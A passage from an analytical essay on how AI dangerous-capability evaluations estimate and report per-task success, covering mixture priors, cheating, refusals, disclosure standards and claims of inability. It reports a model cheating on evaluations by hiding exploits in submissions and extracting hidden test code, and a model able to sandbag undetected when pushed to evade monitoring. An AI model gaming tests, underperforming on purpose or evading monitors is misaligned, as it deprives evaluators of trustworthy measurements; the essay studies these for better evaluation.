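A mixture prior allows for more than one kind of task. For example, 99% of tasks might share a success probability of 9.5%, the average across the 99 tasks without a perfect record, while for the remaining 1% every success probability is equally likely. The two priors give similar estimates for most tasks but very different ones for the task with a perfect record.

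| Successes in five attempts | Observed rate | Estimate with the single-peaked prior | Estimate with the mixture prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 12% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 40% | 16% | 10% |
| 5 | 100% | 27% | 85% |

The chance that the last task is reliably solved is practically zero with the single-peaked prior and 47% with the mixture. If evaluators kept the single-peaked prior fixed, they would need about 170 successes in a row before the estimate reached 90%.

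The mixture depends on a guess about how common unusual tasks are, but reducing their assumed share from 1% to 0.1% lowers the estimate only from 85% to 82%. The effect is small because a task with a 9.5% success probability would almost never be solved in all five attempts. The counts are also some evidence that the single-peaked prior fits badly, since under that prior only about one suite in 70 would contain a task with five successes.

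However, an evaluator who chose between the priors with a standard method, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), would miss the warning. BIC scores a model on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter. A mixture of two beta distributions has three more parameters than a single beta distribution, and on these data it doesn't improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. BIC therefore selects the single beta distribution, which gives an estimate of 27%.

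Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, used BIC to choose between one and four beta distributions for results on maths and science questions. BIC selected a single distribution in 95% of fits, though they acknowledge that it may not be the best criterion. Their method is still useful for its main purpose, predicting measures for a whole suite. With five attempts at each of 3,600 science questions, it cut the average error in two 60-attempt measures, one of them pass^60, from 13.7 percentage points to 1.4. They recommend direct estimates when there are enough attempts.

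Fitting a single beta distribution sometimes shrinks estimates only slightly. In a suite of 50 tasks with five attempts each, a model might solve one task every time, four tasks once and the other 45 never. The best fit is about Beta(0.05, 1.1), which peaks at zero and has a long tail. The estimated success rate for the task with the perfect record is then 82%. Shrinkage was much stronger in the suite of 100 because many tasks there had one or two successes, which made the tasks look about equally hard.

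Some researchers assume from the start that questions fall into two groups. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) reports that when several AI judges assess the same question, the number of correct judgments often clusters near zero or near the total. It therefore uses a mixture of two distributions, one for easy questions and one for hard ones.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) warns that fitting a shared beta distribution to raw success rates can give overconfident results when there are few attempts, because it ignores the noise in each rate. Fitting it to the counts of successes and attempts avoids this. Evaluators can also analyse the tasks separately to see how much difference pooling makes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which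 compared novices with AI help to novices using the internet, fitted both separate and pooled models to its five tasks.

Pilditch's program uses a single bell curve for the log-odds of success, and he cautions that shrinkage can make its intervals unreliable when performance is close to 0% or 100%. Whatever the prior, evaluators can use pooled estimates to choose candidate tasks, but they should confirm those candidates with new attempts. For the task with five successes in five, a few more attempts would show whether 27% or 85% was closer to the true success rate.

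### Checking that the successes are genuine

Twenty-nine passes in a row show that the model reliably passes the check, but the model may still be unable to do the task. The answer may be in a file that the model can read, or the check may accept a wrong solution. Repeated attempts don't expose these problems, because the same leak or bug can help the model every time. In a suite with a low average, a faulty task may even be the one that the model is most likely to pass every time.

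Evaluators can test a task's check simply by submitting solutions already known to be correct or incorrect. Nguyen required the check for every software task to accept a correct reference solution and reject an empty one. Of 653 tasks, 579 loaded properly and passed both tests. Submitting an empty solution won't reveal every weakness in a check, so evaluators also need to examine how the model passed.

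METR (2026) found that cheating greatly affected its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

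| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks.

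The way evaluators score cheating can decide whether a single task looks reliably solved. Suppose a model passes all ten attempts but cheats in four. Its success rate is 100% if cheating counts as success and 60% if it counts as failure. Discarding the four attempts leaves six successes in six, with a lower confidence limit of 61%. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, since it might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut, but discarding them may overestimate it if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Reporting the number of honest successes, passes with cheating, and failures would let readers judge for themselves.

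To classify attempts in this way, evaluators have to look at the transcripts, which record the model's messages, its tool use and the results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* points out that pass rates show how often agents fail but not why. Its case study covers 6,390 transcripts from nine models, with each model making ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks.

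The institute looked for transcripts with fewer than two messages from the model, which would have suggested a lucky guess or broken grading, and found none. This quick check is useful, but it can't rule out a longer attempt in which the model finds a leaked answer. Models could also submit unlimited answers, so a long transcript might contain many guesses. The institute's manual review focused on failed attempts because it was looking for bugs and untapped ability. Evaluators should also read the successful attempts to confirm that a task is reliably solved.

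Failed attempts can also be misleading when they are refusals. One model refused in at least 30% of its attempts, and the institute said it couldn't comment on whether the model could have solved those tasks. If a model solves a task in seven of ten attempts and refuses in the other three, its observed success rate is 70%, even though it succeeded every time it tried.

Evaluators can use another AI model to search transcripts for particular statements instead of reading every transcript themselves. The institute paid about £30 to check 90 long, failed transcripts for one statement this way. At that price, checking 29 attempts would cost about £10 per statement. The institute found that the searches worked better on individual messages than on whole transcripts, but it only spot-checked the results. It recommends using several methods and publishing the results of these checks alongside the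 scores.

If the transcripts show a leaked answer or a faulty check, evaluators can repair the task and test the model again. The earlier successes no longer count, because the model's success rate may be different on the repaired task. Confirming a success rate of at least 90% therefore takes another 29 successes in a row.

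## What published capability reports disclose

Evaluators can retest a task to find out whether a model solves it reliably, but everyone else depends on what the evaluators publish. Readers can usually tell from published figures whether a suite with a low average score could contain a reliably solved task, but rarely whether it does. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reports six scores below 20% on pass-or-fail suites that OpenAI used to test for dangerous capabilities. Five of these suites could contain a reliably solved task, but the card does not include the per-task results needed to check whether they do.

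### Surveys and reporting standards

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argued that aggregate scores and a lack of access to results limit what people can learn about AI systems. According to the Santa Fe Institute, they recommended releasing a model's result on every item so that outside researchers could analyze the results further. VentureBeat quoted Burnell as saying that a 90th-percentile score on the bar exam is not enough to decide whether to trust a model with legal work, because the model may fail at important or common tasks. A poor score can also hide successes, and item-by-item results would reveal these as well as hidden failures.

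*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a later standard for dangerous-capability tests, requires less disclosure. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed after consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. A report must give suitable summary statistics, such as the mean or maximum score, and a measure of uncertainty. It must state the number of runs only to receive full credit. A plot of the full distribution is "encouraged, but not necessary".

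A report could therefore earn full credit for its statistics without revealing a reliably solved task. Ten runs each of the even and lopsided suites from the start would give about the same average and pooled standard error. The maximum would mislead by making the even suite look more worrying, even though it has no reliably solved task. In the standard's worked example, the maximum is the best score from one run of the whole test. The best of ten runs would usually score 4% or 6% on the even suite, while every run of the lopsided suite would score 2%.

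*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against this standard. These three reports were among the most detailed of their time. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving a sample question and stating what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

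Reed and colleagues didn't count per-task results, since the standard doesn't require them. Their closest finding concerns the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. All three companies used a version of it, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals. The other two gave human scores for comparison, which Google DeepMind did not. Without an interval, readers have one less way to estimate how much success rates vary between tasks.

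The audit also shows why per-task rates need a description of the tasks. Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example. Reed and colleagues pointed out that readers couldn't tell whether the questions called for simple facts or for reasoning and planning. If a model averaged 9% on such a set by answering the same three questions correctly every time, readers would need to know which kind those three were.

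### Recent suites and what their figures allow

The table covers the newer GPT-6 Astra card's nine cybersecurity suites and three pass-or-fail suites that OpenAI used to look for Critical biological capability or AI self-improvement. It counts only what OpenAI states in writing, not values shown only in charts. The exception is the ExploitGym score, which comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The last row is a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

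In the final column, the figures "allow" a reliably solved task if at least one task could have an observed success rate of 90% or more, and "show" one if at least one task must have a rate that high.

| Suite | Tasks | Attempts per task | Headline measure | GPT-6 Astra's result | Reliably solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 | 5 | Best result across attempts | 100% | Allowed |
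| ExploitBench, newer flaws | not stated | not stated | Code-execution rate | chart only | Unclear |
| SEC-bench Pro | 183 | not stated | Flaws found | chart only | Unclear |
| ExploitGym | 869 | not stated | Share exploited | 42.4% | Allowed |
| SRE-Bench | 262 | 4 | pass@1 and pass@4 | 99.2% at pass@4 | Allowed |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 | not stated | Tasks solved | 10 | Allowed |
| FrontierCyber | 226 | not stated | Tasks solved | 86 | Allowed |
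| CyScenarioBench | 10 | not stated | Average and tasks solved | 59%, 9 solved | Allowed |
| Atomic Challenges | 22 | not stated | Tasks solved and category averages | 20 solved; 100%, 100% and 52% | Shown |
| Protein binding | 492 binding sites | not stated | Average | 0.0% | Ruled out |
| DNA design | 550 | not stated | Average | 11.27% | Allowed |
| Research debugging | 41 | not stated | Average | 78.05% | Allowed |
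| Zero Energy (AISI) | 1 | 12 | Successes and attempts | 11 of 11, plus one interrupted run | Shown |

In its card, OpenAI states the number of attempts per task for two of 12 evaluation suites and gives per-task success rates for none. The reported results are compatible with a reliably solved task in eight suites, show at least one such task in one suite, and rule out any in another. The remaining two suites are unclear. These proportions come from one company's card and may not hold for Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

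Irregular's Atomic Challenges is the suite that shows reliably solved tasks. Astra averaged 100% in two of its three categories, so it must have solved every task in them on practically every attempt. Only an average of 100% or exactly zero is as informative as a full table of per-task results. However, this result is not an example of a low average concealing reliably solved tasks, because the averages in these two categories are high.

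The card also reports results for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Across the two models, six scores are below 20%: both models' scores on protein binding and DNA design, and Sol's on Sandbox Bench and FrontierCyber. Only Astra's 0.0% on protein binding rules out a reliably solved task. Each of the other five could hide one or more, but we can't determine from these figures whether any do.

A low average on the DNA design test could conceal a dangerous ability. Models had to design DNA sequences that bind to one of 11 proteins called transcription factors, with 50 prompts for each. OpenAI compared the designs with those of a freely available program and had treated a 90% win rate as a sign of possible danger. Astra's win rate of 11.27% matches 62 wins in 550 comparisons. It could have won 45 of the 50 comparisons for one transcription factor, which is 90%, and only 17 across the other ten. OpenAI has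 retired the test for other reasons, including that it scored designs with another model's predictions instead of laboratory measurements.

Splitting the Sandbox Bench results by category shows where each model succeeded. Sol broke one of the five runtimes (systems that execute programs) and none of the 14 file parsers or three network proxies, so its success rate was 4.5% overall, but 20% on runtimes and zero elsewhere. Astra broke four runtimes, five parsers and one proxy. Defenders can see from this split which kind of software is most exposed, but not whether Sol could break the same runtime again.

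FrontierCyber, another of Irregular's suites, tests whether models can find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, or 38%, and Sol solved 34, or 15%. Among its successes, Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One lets someone without an account read and change any data in a widely used cloud database system. A model that could find only that flaw would score 0.4%.

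Neither model solved any of FrontierCyber's seven "Elite" challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of attempts. A single failure at each challenge would be weak evidence, but a model with a 90% chance of solving a given challenge would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing it five times in a row.

Low scores now matter most in biology, because OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity but only High in biology (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Most of OpenAI's current tests for Critical biological capability score numerical predictions rather than tasks that a model solves or fails, but an average can still hide a strong result. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 on predicting protein function, below the threshold of 0.60. That score is a mean over three sets of laboratory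 measurements, so it could come from scores of 0.80, 0.30 and 0.10 or from three scores of 0.40.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem halted the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI’s Most Challenging Cyber*, 2026).

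Readers can calculate from these counts that GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs put the 95% lower limit on its success probability at 78%, which is strong but not enough to confirm 90%. They can also see that GPT-6 Astra's missing run was not a failure, so its observed success rate is 100%, not 92%.

### What each format loses

The same results can look very different depending on the reporting format. For example, suppose three models each make 16 attempts at each of 20 tasks, ten easy and ten hard. Model A solves one hard task on every attempt and solves no other tasks. Model B solves all ten easy tasks and six hard ones, each on only one attempt. Model C solves the same 16 tasks as Model B on every attempt.

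| Format | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare average | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| Average and tasks solved at least once | 5%, 1 task | 5%, 16 tasks | 80%, 16 tasks |
| Pass or fail per task over 16 attempts | 1 pass | 16 passes | 16 passes |
| pass@16 by difficulty | easy 0%, hard 10% | easy 100%, hard 60% | easy 100%, hard 60% |
| Full table | 16 of 16 on one task, 0 of 16 on 19 | 1 of 16 on 16 tasks, 0 of 16 on four | 16 of 16 on 16 tasks, 0 of 16 on four |

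The average alone doesn't distinguish Model A from Model B, even though only Model A has a reliable skill. If a report also gives the number of tasks solved at least once, all three models can be told apart. In less extreme cases, such as GPT-5.4's results on CyScenarioBench, the two figures are still consistent with a wide range of success rates on the best task.

In its earlier system cards, OpenAI used the pass-or-fail format for its cyber range, a set of simulated network attacks. A model had 16 trials at each scenario, and one success counted the same as 16. The format makes Model B look as capable as Model C, and Model A look the weakest of the three.

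In this format, a fail is much stronger evidence than a pass. A fail means that all 16 attempts failed, which puts the 95% upper limit on the success probability at 17% and practically rules out a reliably solved task. A pass requires only one success, so it puts the lower limit at just 0.3%, whereas 16 recorded successes would put it at 83%. OpenAI could have made the passes equally informative by also publishing the number of successes for each scenario.

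ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in a JavaScript engine, is scored even more generously. For each flaw, evaluators list 16 signs of progress, and OpenAI credits every sign that appears in any of five attempts. A model that shows four signs in one attempt and four different ones in another gets credit for eight, even if no single attempt showed all eight. If any attempt takes full control, the flaw counts as fully exploited. Astra's 100% could therefore mean that it succeeded in all five attempts at each flaw or in only one of the five.

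Reporting pass@k by difficulty tier shows how hard the solved tasks were. Model A's one success was on a hard task, but a reader who saw only "1 pass" might assume the task was easy. This format can't distinguish Model B from Model C, because pass@16 doesn't reflect how often a model solved each task. Publishing pass@1 for each tier as well would distinguish them. Irregular's FrontierCyber results partly follow the by-tier format, giving a total for the whole suite and a separate count for the Elite tier.

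Even a full table of per-task results may not show that some tasks are near-copies of others. SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, has 262 tasks based on 19 programs, or about 14 versions of each. A model that had mastered one program might solve all its versions and nothing else, for an average of about 5%. The table would show 14 reliably solved tasks, but readers couldn't tell that the model had only one narrow skill unless they knew that those tasks came from the same program.

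### Reasons for withholding detail

Evaluators have some good reasons not to publish everything, the most serious being that the details could help an attacker. OpenAI withheld the names of the software in Sandbox Bench while it worked with the software's developers to disclose the new flaws. It also withheld product names, configurations and methods from separate tests in which Astra broke into a browser and an operating system. McCaslin and colleagues allow companies to leave out hazardous details if they show them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that party.

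Published tasks can also end up in a model's training data. On one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI warned that such knowledge may have inflated the model's score. Reed and colleagues acknowledged the risk but thought publishing a single sample question was much safer than publishing a whole benchmark.

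Repeated attempts cost money, and companies often write their reports under intense time pressure, as McCaslin and colleagues noted. Cost can justify making few attempts at each task, but it doesn't justify withholding the results of attempts already made. OpenAI had results from five attempts per task on ExploitBench and four on SRE-Bench, so its evaluators could have published the number of successes on each task at almost no extra cost.

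Commercial secrecy is harder to judge from outside. Reed and colleagues suggested that companies may not disclose how they draw out a model's abilities because the methods are valuable. Several of OpenAI's biology tests use unpublished data from outside companies and academics. An evaluator such as Irregular may also have promised its clients confidentiality, or may want to keep its tasks private so it can reuse them.

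All these reasons apply to the content of the tasks, which an anonymous histogram does not include. If OpenAI had made five attempts at each Sandbox Bench target, it could have published how many of the 22 targets Astra broke zero, one, two, three, four and five times. Those six counts would not identify any software, describe any exploit or add questions to anyone's training data. They would reveal less about the targets than the split into runtimes, parsers and proxies that OpenAI published.

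A histogram showing that a model can reliably do something dangerous seems to give attackers little beyond what companies already announce. OpenAI, for example, had told readers that Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in a browser. A better objection is that an anonymous histogram doesn't show whether a reliably solved task is trivial or serious. The task might be finding a leaked password or breaking into a bank.

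A short label would often be enough to tell these apart. If a task is too sensitive even to label, an outside reviewer could inspect it and publish a judgement of how serious it is. OpenAI already does something similar in biology, sharing detailed threat scenarios with selected third parties but not with the public.

### A minimal reporting table

A useful report could fit all this into a small table for each suite. The example below uses invented numbers for a suite of 50 hacking tasks. It includes the rows readers need to calculate the spread, and a description of how the evaluators treated refusals and cheating.

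A useful capability report names the exact configuration tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable might repeatedly refuse a task that Mythos solved every time.

The average alone shows only that the model could reliably solve at most two of the 50 tasks. The counts for each task show one candidate, which the model solved in all ten attempts. The evaluators then made 29 new attempts at that task, adding 6% to the original 500, and confirmed a success probability of at least 90%.

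| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Model X, safeguards off |
| Tools and budget per attempt | Command line and debugger, four hours |
| Tasks | 50, none sharing a target |
| Attempts per task | 10 |
| Average success rate | 4.0% |
| Standard error, calculated across tasks | 2.2 percentage points |
| Tasks with no successes | 43 |
| Tasks with 1 success | 4 |
| Tasks with 2 successes | 1 |
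| Tasks with 4 successes | 1 |
| Tasks with 10 successes | 1 |
| Refusals | 6 attempts, counted as failures |
| Passes by cheating | 2 attempts, counted as failures |
| Fresh attempts at the task with 10 successes | 29 successes in 29 |
| 95% lower limit for that task | 90% |
| Description of that task | Exploits a publicly known flaw in a web server; outside reviewer rated it moderately serious |

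## When a low average supports a claim of inability

Even complete per-task results don't show whether a model is dangerous unless someone explains how the tasks relate to the harm. A low average is good evidence of inability if causing the harm would require the model to do many things well, but poor evidence if one task would be enough.

### The argument, premise by premise

A claim of inability that rests on an average has four premises and a conclusion:

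1. Causing the harm requires a model with capability X.
2. A model with capability X would average at least a threshold $t$ on the suite.
3. The tests brought out what the model can do.
4. The model averaged less than $t$.
5. Therefore, the model lacks capability X.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. Reliably solved tasks are a reason to doubt the second premise, because a dangerous capability may show up in only one or two tasks.

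The cybersecurity template by Goemans and colleagues builds the same argument in steps. Developers start with risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. One attacker is a "technical non-expert" with some technical skill, $1,000 and several weeks. The developer has to show that the AI model can't raise this person to the level of an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience. The model has to score below the threshold on two test suites, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them.

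Developers can begin with the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated capabilities, instead of testing every scenario. A model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. But this reasoning assumes that the same tasks are difficult for models and people. o1 solved the Cybench challenge Permuted on every attempt and noisy-crc on only one attempt in ten, even though people took slightly longer to solve Permuted.

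The thresholds come from human performance, which evaluators can measure in experiments or ask experts to estimate. Comparing averages can mislead here too. Suppose a non-expert can solve three tasks out of ten, an apprentice can solve five, and the model can solve three that the non-expert can't. The model's 30% is below the apprentice's 50%, but the non-expert and the model together can solve six tasks. The template allows for an experiment in which people work with the model, which would reveal this, while a fully automated test would not.

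Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in the template as true or false, but suggest that later versions attach probabilities. If each of the four premises above had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 66%.

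OpenAI's protein-function test for GPT-6 Astra is a current example of a threshold based on an average. OpenAI considers the design of novel pathogens one of the bottlenecks on the way to Critical biological capability. As a stand-in for that design work, the model predicts how mutations affect the human protein SHP2, after seeing measurements for about half of the mutations. This task is more constrained than open-ended design, so failing it suggests that the model would struggle with open-ended design too. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra trained not to refuse, and reported the higher of the two scores. That score was 0.40, a mean over three datasets, and the threshold was 0.60. Astra also didn't cross the thresholds on three other tests, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need Critical-level safeguards in biology.

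The threshold is the weakest part. OpenAI said it was difficult to set and based it on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Still, readers can see what result would have worried the company. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain why their results indicated safety. For instance, OpenAI's o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI hadn't explained why it still considered the model below its High threshold.

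### Failures that say little about ability

The third premise requires evaluators to look at why the model failed. In its guidelines for drawing out a model's capabilities, METR distinguishes real limitations, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, from "spurious" failures that a small fix would remove. Spurious failures include refusals and failures caused by accidentally shortened instructions. METR recommends that evaluators fix these failures and run the task again, or count them as successes.

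How an evaluation counts refusals can reverse its conclusion. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as successes, the score rose to 90%.

Poor testing can have an even larger effect. According to Stein-Perlman, other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on an AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow for several attempts.

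In OpenAI's protein-binding test, exactly one of each problem's five candidate proteins binds to the target. The model isn't told how many do. Naming one candidate at random would be right about 20% of the time, but Astra scored 0.0%. A score this far below chance suggests something systematic in how Astra answered, such as naming several candidates or none, so it is weaker evidence that Astra lacks the relevant knowledge than it first appears.

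A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of such deception. By September 2026, OpenAI had found that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Evaluators can no longer assume that a model couldn't sandbag, though this finding doesn't mean Astra did so in its capability tests.

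### One suite, three verdicts

Suppose a model has been properly tested on ten tasks, and its success probabilities are 95%, 15%, 10%, 10%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 0% and 0%. The average is 15%, which is below the 20% threshold for concern. Relying on the average leads to the same conclusion whatever the ten tasks represent, but the conclusion should depend on how the tasks relate to the harm.

| What the harm requires | Figure that matters | Value | Is the claim of inability sound? |
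|---|---|---|---|
| Any one task | Success probability on the best-solved task | 95% | No |
| All ten tasks in sequence | Chance of completing every task | 0% | Yes |
| A large share of the work | Average, weighted by each task's share of the work | 15% with equal weights | Yes |

### When any one task is enough

If each of the ten tasks is to break into a different widely used program, and breaking into any one would cause serious harm, the model is dangerous because it can break into one of them 95% of the time. Its failures on the others don't make that attack less harmful.

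OpenAI's threshold for Critical cybersecurity capability could miss a model that can reliably exploit one hardened critical system but do nothing else. A model can meet the threshold by developing exploits for previously unknown flaws in "many" such systems, or by planning and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. The narrower model might do neither, yet OpenAI's list of catastrophic scenarios includes a self-spreading exploit against a single widely deployed system.

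The best-solved task matters most if the attacker has only one chance. If the attacker can try all ten programs once, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

which is 97% for this suite. But if the model had a 15% chance on every program, the result would still be 80%. So when one success is enough and failures cost nothing, a low average isn't reassuring even if the model solves no task reliably.

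METR (2024) recognised this in an example protocol for testing whether AI systems could cause harm autonomously. The protocol averages success rates over repeated runs, but its tasks mostly don't include one-off harms such as building a bioweapon. For those, METR suggested giving the agent perhaps ten times the budget and letting it choose between parallel attempts, retries and one long effort. The result would measure what someone could achieve with that budget.

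### When every step is needed

Suppose the ten tasks are the steps of one attack. The model can't complete two of them, so it can't carry out the attack alone, even though it succeeds at another step 95% of the time.

A low average is strong evidence here. The chance of completing every step can't be higher than the success rate on the weakest step, and the weakest step can't be above the average. This is true even if success on one step makes success on another more likely. If the steps are independent, the limit is much lower:

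$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i \le m^n$$

If an attack requires ten steps and a model's average success rate across them is 15%, its chance of completing all ten is at most about six in a billion, assuming the steps succeed independently. A high average doesn't show that a model can carry out the attack, because a model that always completes nine steps and never completes the tenth still averages 90%.

OpenAI used this reasoning to set a threshold for the protein-binding test. The GPT-5.5 system card notes that biological experiments are costly and iterative, so errors compound and one weak step can hold back a whole project. OpenAI expected a real change in capability only once the success rate on each step was fairly high, and proposed 50% as the level of concern. Five independent steps at 50% would all succeed about 3% of the time. The later system card for GPT-6 Astra gives the test's past threshold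 as 30%, based on a survey of 20 experts. At that rate, all five steps would succeed about 0.2% of the time.

But a threshold for one step can still hide a reliably solved task. The protein-binding test covers 492 binding sites on 43 proteins, or about 11 sites per protein. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, equivalent to about 37 sites. It could have been right about every site on three proteins and wrong about nearly everything else. Someone interested in one of those three proteins would then have a reliable tool for this step, even though the average was far below either threshold.

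Retries also make a long chain of steps less of a barrier. METR defended its use of averages by arguing that a model with a 10% success rate on routine tasks is extremely unlikely to complete a project that strings together dozens of them. With 24 independent steps and one attempt at each, the chance is $10^{-24}$. But if the model can tell whether each step worked and try it up to 50 times, the chance rises to 88%. Software often shows immediately whether a step worked, while a biological experiment may take days and use up materials, so OpenAI's argument is more convincing in biology than it would be for much of hacking.

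Attackers can also do some steps themselves. A person who could complete nine of the ten steps, and needed help only with the one that the model solves 95% of the time, would have a 95% chance of carrying out the attack. Evaluators therefore need to know which steps the attacker can already do, as well as the model's success rate on each step. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical biological capability either by helping an expert create a novel threat or by completing the whole engineering process without a person.

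Direct evidence about the weakest step supports a claim of inability better than a low average does. In OpenAI's tests on hardened software, GPT-5.5 researched for days and found promising memory flaws, but it never produced a complete exploit on its own. OpenAI identified the bottleneck as judging which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into control of the program. This supports a claim that GPT-5.5 couldn't complete such attacks alone, though a skilled person might have supplied the missing judgement.

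### When the harm requires breadth

Finally, suppose the ten tasks are a sample of a research engineer's work. A model that does one of them well and the rest poorly can't replace the engineer. In this case the average is the right kind of measure, because it estimates how much of the job the model can do.

OpenAI defines High capability in AI self-improvement by comparison with a capable engineer, so its use of averages makes sense. Astra scored 78.05% on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, which is equivalent to fixing 32 of them. OpenAI still placed this below its indicative threshold for High. The average is high by most standards, but experienced researchers had fixed all of these bugs, taking hours or days on each, and a capable engineer's job involves much more than debugging.

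Each task should count in proportion to its share of the work. In the suite of ten, if the task with a 95% success rate took half the engineer's time and the other nine split the rest equally, the weighted average would be 51% instead of 15%. A developer could then hand about half the job to the model, which might speed up research considerably without replacing anyone.

METR's protocol shows how an average can mislead even when breadth matters. It groups tasks by the time they take a person, averages the success rate within each group, and converts the total into a time horizon. One example model solves at least 70% of tasks in every group up to 16 hours and none of the longer ones, which gives it a horizon of 8.2 hours. Another has a horizon of just 2.8 hours because it solves only 70% of 4- to 15-minute tasks, even though it also solves 30% of week-long tasks and 20% of month-long ones.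 METR treats the second pattern as a red flag and advises evaluators to assume the overall score is misleading.

Evaluators can also support a claim about breadth with other benchmarks and long-term trends, as METR did when it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. This evidence helps them judge general ability, but it would reveal little about whether a model could reliably exploit one particular program.

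### Objections to judging by individual tasks

A task that a model solves reliably may be the easiest one in the suite, or harmless, but the average success rate doesn't show whether it is. To find out, experts would need to review each reliably solved task and judge what the ability to solve it would allow an attacker to do. They would need to consider whether free tools already do the same thing, whether the target resembles systems in use, and what else the attacker would have to supply.

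A biology test from the GPT-6 Astra card shows why such a review is worthwhile. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran a test called Advanced Screening Evasion on versions of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol trained not to refuse. Their average scores were almost identical, at 0.728 and 0.726, and would not have given SecureBio a reason to examine individual responses. But Astra also gave the first response SecureBio had seen that earned full credit on both of the test's criteria. SecureBio's experts examined it and had concerns about its efficiency and reliability, which left its practical value uncertain.

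A second objection is that the best result among many tasks is partly luck. METR's reasons for preferring an average to the maximum included this noise and the risk that the model has memorised one task. METR also warned that a rule based on a single success gives developers more room to repeat a test until they get the result they want.

These are good reasons not to base a verdict on the highest observed rate, but fresh attempts at the same task can correct for luck. Memorisation needs separate evidence, and METR's guidelines advise evaluators to find specific signs of it, such as long passages copied from a published solution, before they exclude a task with a high score. Evaluators can also use the average to track progress over time, because it is stable, and use individual tasks to decide whether a specific danger exists.

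If every reliably solved task counted as dangerous, no model would ever pass a sufficiently large suite, because the suite would contain something the model can do. Evaluators could avoid this problem by deciding before the test which tasks would matter even if the model failed the others. In doing so, they would also state what result would change their minds, as Stein-Perlman wanted companies to do.

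The last objection is that real operations differ from tests. A model may break into a simulated network with no defenders but fail against a company whose staff are watching. Irregular, which tests each hacking skill separately, reported that GPT-5.5 averaged 98% on simulated network attacks but only 54% on evading detection. It thought weak operational security would limit the model in the real world.

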